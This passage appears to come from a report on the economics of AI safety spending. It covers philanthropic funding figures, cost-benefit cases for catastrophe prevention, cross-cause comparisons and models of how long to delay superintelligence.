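According to DT Next, the 2024 figure of just over $100 million comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who searched grant databases. Spending has grown quickly since. Figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026 (this report's sums). The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

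These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, and several 2026 figures extrapolate from the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and young people's use of AI. Differences in what each source counts may explain part of the jump from 2024 to 2025. But the digest leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, and company spending could be large. If laboratories really devoted 5 percent of their computing power to safety, as Gan assumes, that alone could exceed all the philanthropy.

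Even so, the newer figures weaken one argument for spending more. A hundredth of Jones's budget of 1 percent of GDP is $3.1 billion, which is about thirty times the 2024 estimate but less than twice what these funders expect to give in 2026. The full budget is still about 170 times the expected 2026 giving (calculated for this report) and some 3,000 times the 2024 estimate.

### What a much larger budget could buy

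The results of a small field are a poor guide to what a budget hundreds or thousands of times larger would achieve. To illustrate, if $100 million removed 1 percent of the risk, a thousand times as much money could not remove 1,000 percent. If each doubling of the budget instead removed 1 percent of the remaining risk, a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, would remove about 10 percent. A few years of data from the small field could not show which pattern holds at the larger scale.

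The most obvious shortage is of researchers. At $1 million a year each, including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people, about 15 times the number of AI authors whom Grace and colleagues could contact at six leading venues (calculated for this report). A rapid expansion would therefore have to rely on newcomers or bid up the salaries of people who already do the work.

Funders would also need staff to choose the projects. Coefficient Giving has 70 staff for the $1 billion it expects to give in 2026. At that ratio, distributing $310 billion a year would take about 22,000 people (also calculated here). Funders with less time for each grant would find it harder to turn down weak proposals, and companies would have more reason to describe ordinary product research as safety work.

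Some safety measures can absorb a lot of money without many more researchers. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could agree to use safer designs that are ten times less efficient, with society paying for the extra chips and electricity. Companies could also run costly systems that monitor their AI around the clock. Such measures might have little effect until they are done at a large scale, in which case today's average would understate the effect of a big budget. AI may also ease the shortage of researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Gan cites, argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but higher productivity is not a measure of how much risk the extra research removes.

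The AI Futures Project proposes a way to expand safety research despite this uncertainty. The government would first require companies to spend about 5 percent of their computing power on safety research and to publish nearly all the results. The share is low enough that little would be lost if all of it advanced AI's capabilities instead. Regulators would adjust the rules until the research seemed to produce progress on safety without much progress on capability, and only then raise the requirement to around 25 percent.

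## How the results are used to justify and rank spending

Most people who set safety budgets can't wait for better measurements. Advocates already use economic calculations to argue that the world spends too little on AI safety. Donors and researchers use similar calculations to compare safety with other causes, such as global health, or to choose among safety projects. These purposes require different inputs, which rarely include a growth forecast.

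### Arguing that the total is too small

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make one of the most detailed cases for government spending. They use no growth model and instead apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. They propose a set of programmes that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

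A cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

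About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not require anyone to value future generations. The argument also discounts the value of a life over time while otherwise keeping it fixed. If incomes grow, this undervalues later lives, so faster growth would strengthen the case for spending.

The estimate is weakest on how much the spending would reduce risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, while 0.5 points is more than a quarter (calculated for this report). Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, including some $300 billion for biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI. They can justify the pandemic programmes from the cost and frequency of disasters like Covid-19 alone, but AI has no such record. The high return on the whole package is therefore little evidence about the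 return on AI spending. On their most cautious values, $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million (also calculated for this report).

Shulman and Thornley avoid the longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think it goes too far because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in extinction risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. Cost-benefit analysis sets a limit on how much governments should spend.

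Others have used Jones's paper to support much bolder claims. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the world spent in 2024. The post equates 1 to 8 percent of GDP with $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion. The larger problem is that these multiples depend on every assumption in Jones's model, including the mismatched units that make a 1 percent risk look sufficient. Showing only that the next $100 million is worth spending does not require knowing the best total.

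### Safety compared with other ways of saving lives

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth $3.4 billion. The table shows the return on a $100 million programme for three possible effects, and the cost per life saved if the world's 8.2 billion people count equally (all calculated for this report).

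| Cut in extinction risk | Value of American lives saved per dollar | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $34 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $3.40 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | $0.34 | $1.2 million |

For a US agency that counts only American lives, the $100 million programme breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by about one in 34 million. A donor who could give the money to any cause faces a stricter test. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. To match those charities, the programme would have to cut extinction risk by about 2.4 in a million (calculated for this report), if only people alive today count.

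Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use standard values and count American lives. Both positions are reasonable, because a regulator asks whether a programme is worth more than it costs, while a donor asks whether anything else would do more good. The programme in the last row of the table fails the regulator's test if only American lives are counted, yet it costs $1.2 million per life saved worldwide, the same as Platypus Economics calculated for airbags. A growth forecast hardly affects these comparisons, because both sides count lives.

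It can matter more when future generations are counted. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* is a software tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk (extinction and other permanent disasters). Users enter a range for each uncertain input, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations of values from those ranges. It reports the benefit per $1,000 spent in a unit equivalent to a year of healthy life.

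For existential risk, the tool assumes that a project changes the danger for a few decades at most, and may accidentally increase it. After that, the estimate depends on population rather than income. By default, the tool counts only the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can extend the period and let humanity settle other star systems. The result then depends mainly on how soon humanity dies out and how fast it spreads, and there is little evidence about either.

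When the model assumes a long future, the average benefit swings between positive and negative from one run of the program to the next. As a simplified example, suppose a project prevents extinction in one simulation out of 100,000 and causes it in one out of 300,000. A set of 150,000 simulations would then contain, on average, 1.5 extinctions prevented and 0.5 caused. About 12 percent of such sets would contain more extinctions caused than prevented, and another 26 percent would contain equal numbers (calculated for this report). Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

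Running more simulations cannot correct badly chosen input ranges. Rethink Priorities warns that a range can make ignorance look like knowledge. It also warns that the tool draws each input independently, so it misses any correlation between them. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly, their average value could become strongly negative. Rethink Priorities therefore treats the tool as one source of evidence and not as a way to settle which cause is best.

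### Choosing among safety projects

The value of the future matters less when a funder compares two projects that address the same danger. Suppose two projects cost the same, and one lowers the risk of extinction in 2035 by three in a million while the other lowers it by one in a million. The first is three times as good whether survival is worth $3.4 quadrillion or a thousand times more, because that value multiplies both benefits equally. A growth forecast may determine whether either project deserves funding, but it cannot change their ranking, which depends on how effective they are. The evidence on the effectiveness of such projects is poor.

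If the dangers arrive at different dates, the value of the future no longer cancels out of the comparison, because an earlier extinction also destroys the years in between. For example, one project might reduce the risk of extinction five years from now, while another reduces the risk 15 years from now by 25 percent more. With a 3 percent rate of pure time preference, a constant population and a year of life today worth six years' consumption, the early project is worth 8 percent more if incomes stay the same. Under log utility and 30 percent growth, the later project is worth 8 percent more, because a larger share of the value lies far in the future. With γ at 2, the early project is worth more even at 30 percent growth (all calculated for this report).

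Projects may also prevent different harms. One project might cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, while another cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity by 20 in a million. The second project would save twice as many present lives. But if survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild, only extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. The first project would then be better if those generations count for more than everyone alive today.

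Finally, some ways of surviving lead to a poorer future. A permanent ban on advanced AI and a reliable method of controlling it might both prevent extinction, but a ban would give up the extra growth. Under the assumptions of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a future with 10 percent growth is worth 5 percent more than one with 2 percent growth if γ is 2, and 57 percent more under log utility. If the ban removed a quarter more risk than the control method, it would be the better choice with γ at 2 but the worse one under log utility (calculated for this report). People might also survive under a permanent dictatorship, and growth models do not measure how much worse that would be.

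### Projects too large to judge one at a time

Ranking projects separately works when each is small compared with the economy, but Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this method can fail when projects are large.

In their example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit at a later date, but two catastrophes will each halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption both now and later. With γ at 2 and no discounting, total well-being is:

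| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each of the two identical projects looks worthwhile on its own, because people would give up as much as 40 percent of consumption for it and it costs 35 percent. But paying for one makes people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. After the first project, they would give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to prevent the second catastrophe, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

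Funding the best project first and then considering the next can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large catastrophe and two smaller ones. If society can prevent only one, it should prevent the large one. Preventing all three is better than preventing the large one alone, but preventing only the two smaller ones is best. Under log utility these complications disappear, and society should prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

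Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven real dangers, none of them AI, using numbers they call speculative. With γ at 2, society should prevent five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With γ at 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

Whether this matters for AI safety depends on the size of the budget. With γ at 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption makes a further dollar of consumption only 2 percent more valuable, so other life-saving programmes can be judged almost as before. Giving up 15.8 percent, as in Jones's published baseline, would make it 41 percent more valuable, and other programmes would have to save 41 percent more lives per dollar to be worth funding (calculated for this report).

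Other dangers also affect the value of preventing a catastrophe. In Martin and Pindyck's example, people would pay 33 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if they also faced a second, because the second would leave them poorer and less able to bear another loss. A second threat has the opposite effect if it could cause extinction, because surviving AI is worth less if something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

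### How much future is at stake

The philosopher David Thorstad uses that point in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his simplest model, every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r in total, counting all the centuries that might follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the benefit is

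f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

Reducing risk is worth more if the future is assumed to improve, but the increase is much larger for people who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century when r is 20 percent, and 50 times when r is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, the multiples are 4.5 and about 50,000. An optimistic forecast of long-run growth therefore adds little to the case for safety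 if humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit.

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value is to assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20 percent (calculated for this report). Thorstad finds little support for this assumption. AI could make it true by helping to control other dangers, or false by creating new ones.

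*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk of extinction may be much lower than critics assume. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's figure of 0.1 percent a year was at least ten times too high. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01 percent it would last 10,000. Someone who finds both rates equally plausible should therefore expect humanity to last about 5,500 years (calculated for this report). The lower rate accounts for most of that average because it allows a much longer future.

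The dispute hardly affects arguments based on people alive today. A 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk would save an expected 164 million of them (also calculated here), and neither Jones's baseline nor Shulman and Thornley's argument depends on a long future. The dispute matters for donors who rank existential risk above every other cause because of future generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also dispute that ranking, using standard models of population. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common errors have inflated the estimates used to support it.

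### Very small probabilities

In the $100 million example, the programme is an excellent investment if it cuts the risk by one in a million and a waste of money if it cuts it by one in 100 million. No available evidence can distinguish between those effects. Giving a cost-effectiveness figure to two significant digits is therefore falsely precise, because the assumed risk reduction, which determines the result, could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

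Some philosophers also object to letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide how to spend money, a problem they call fanaticism. A programme that cuts extinction risk by one in a million saves 340 Americans on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Accident records can show whether airbags save lives, but no later record could show whether such a programme worked.

One answer to this objection is that a small project can be part of a large effort. If their effects added up, a thousand such programmes would cost $100 billion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is not a tiny probability by the standards of public safety. The objection is stronger against a project justified by a minute chance of protecting trillions of future people. For ordinary safety work, it is more informative to state how much a project must reduce the risk to break even and ask whether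 that reduction is plausible. This still requires judgement, but readers can see where it is used.

### Spending more or waiting longer

Delaying powerful AI is another way to reduce the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile for people alive now. The main benefit in his model is longer life, and economic growth appears only indirectly, in versions where life also becomes better. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

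Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom sets their yearly death rate at 2.5 percent, or one in 40, to match the 40 years of remaining life. Actual deaths, which he puts at 170,000 a day, come to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year (calculated for this report). The best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

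where p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Yearly fall in risk from research | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
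|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

The last column does not depend on the starting risk, so a breakthrough that lowers the starting risk does not make the launch safer. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year and a breakthrough cuts the starting risk from 50 to 20 percent, the best launch date comes almost nine years earlier, but the risk at launch is still 19 percent. People gain only by getting the benefits of AI sooner. Faster yearly progress does lower the risk at launch. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), reached a related conclusion, that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers would be willing to take larger gambles.

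Safety spending and delay also work better together, because faster research reduces the risk only if there is time before launch. With a starting risk of 20 percent, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting for the best moment to launch adds less than one year. If extra spending raises that to 50 percent a year, waiting 2.6 years adds about 150 years (calculated for this report).

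The results change greatly with the weight given to future people. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the eight-month delay in the table to 2.6 years. By this report's calculation, which uses the same reasoning, a planner who cared only about humanity's long-term survival, and put the extinction risk from other dangers at 0.1 percent a year, would wait 29 years and launch at a risk of just under 1 percent. Bostrom leaves that point of view for later work.

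Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. A badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by letting computing power build up until progress resumes suddenly. Bostrom says the models do not justify any particular policy on their own. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

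The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, with superintelligence arriving in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The difference could come from the inputs rather than the method. If the starting risk is 75 percent, a figure the group has used as an example, and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 13 years (calculated for this report), ending around 2040.
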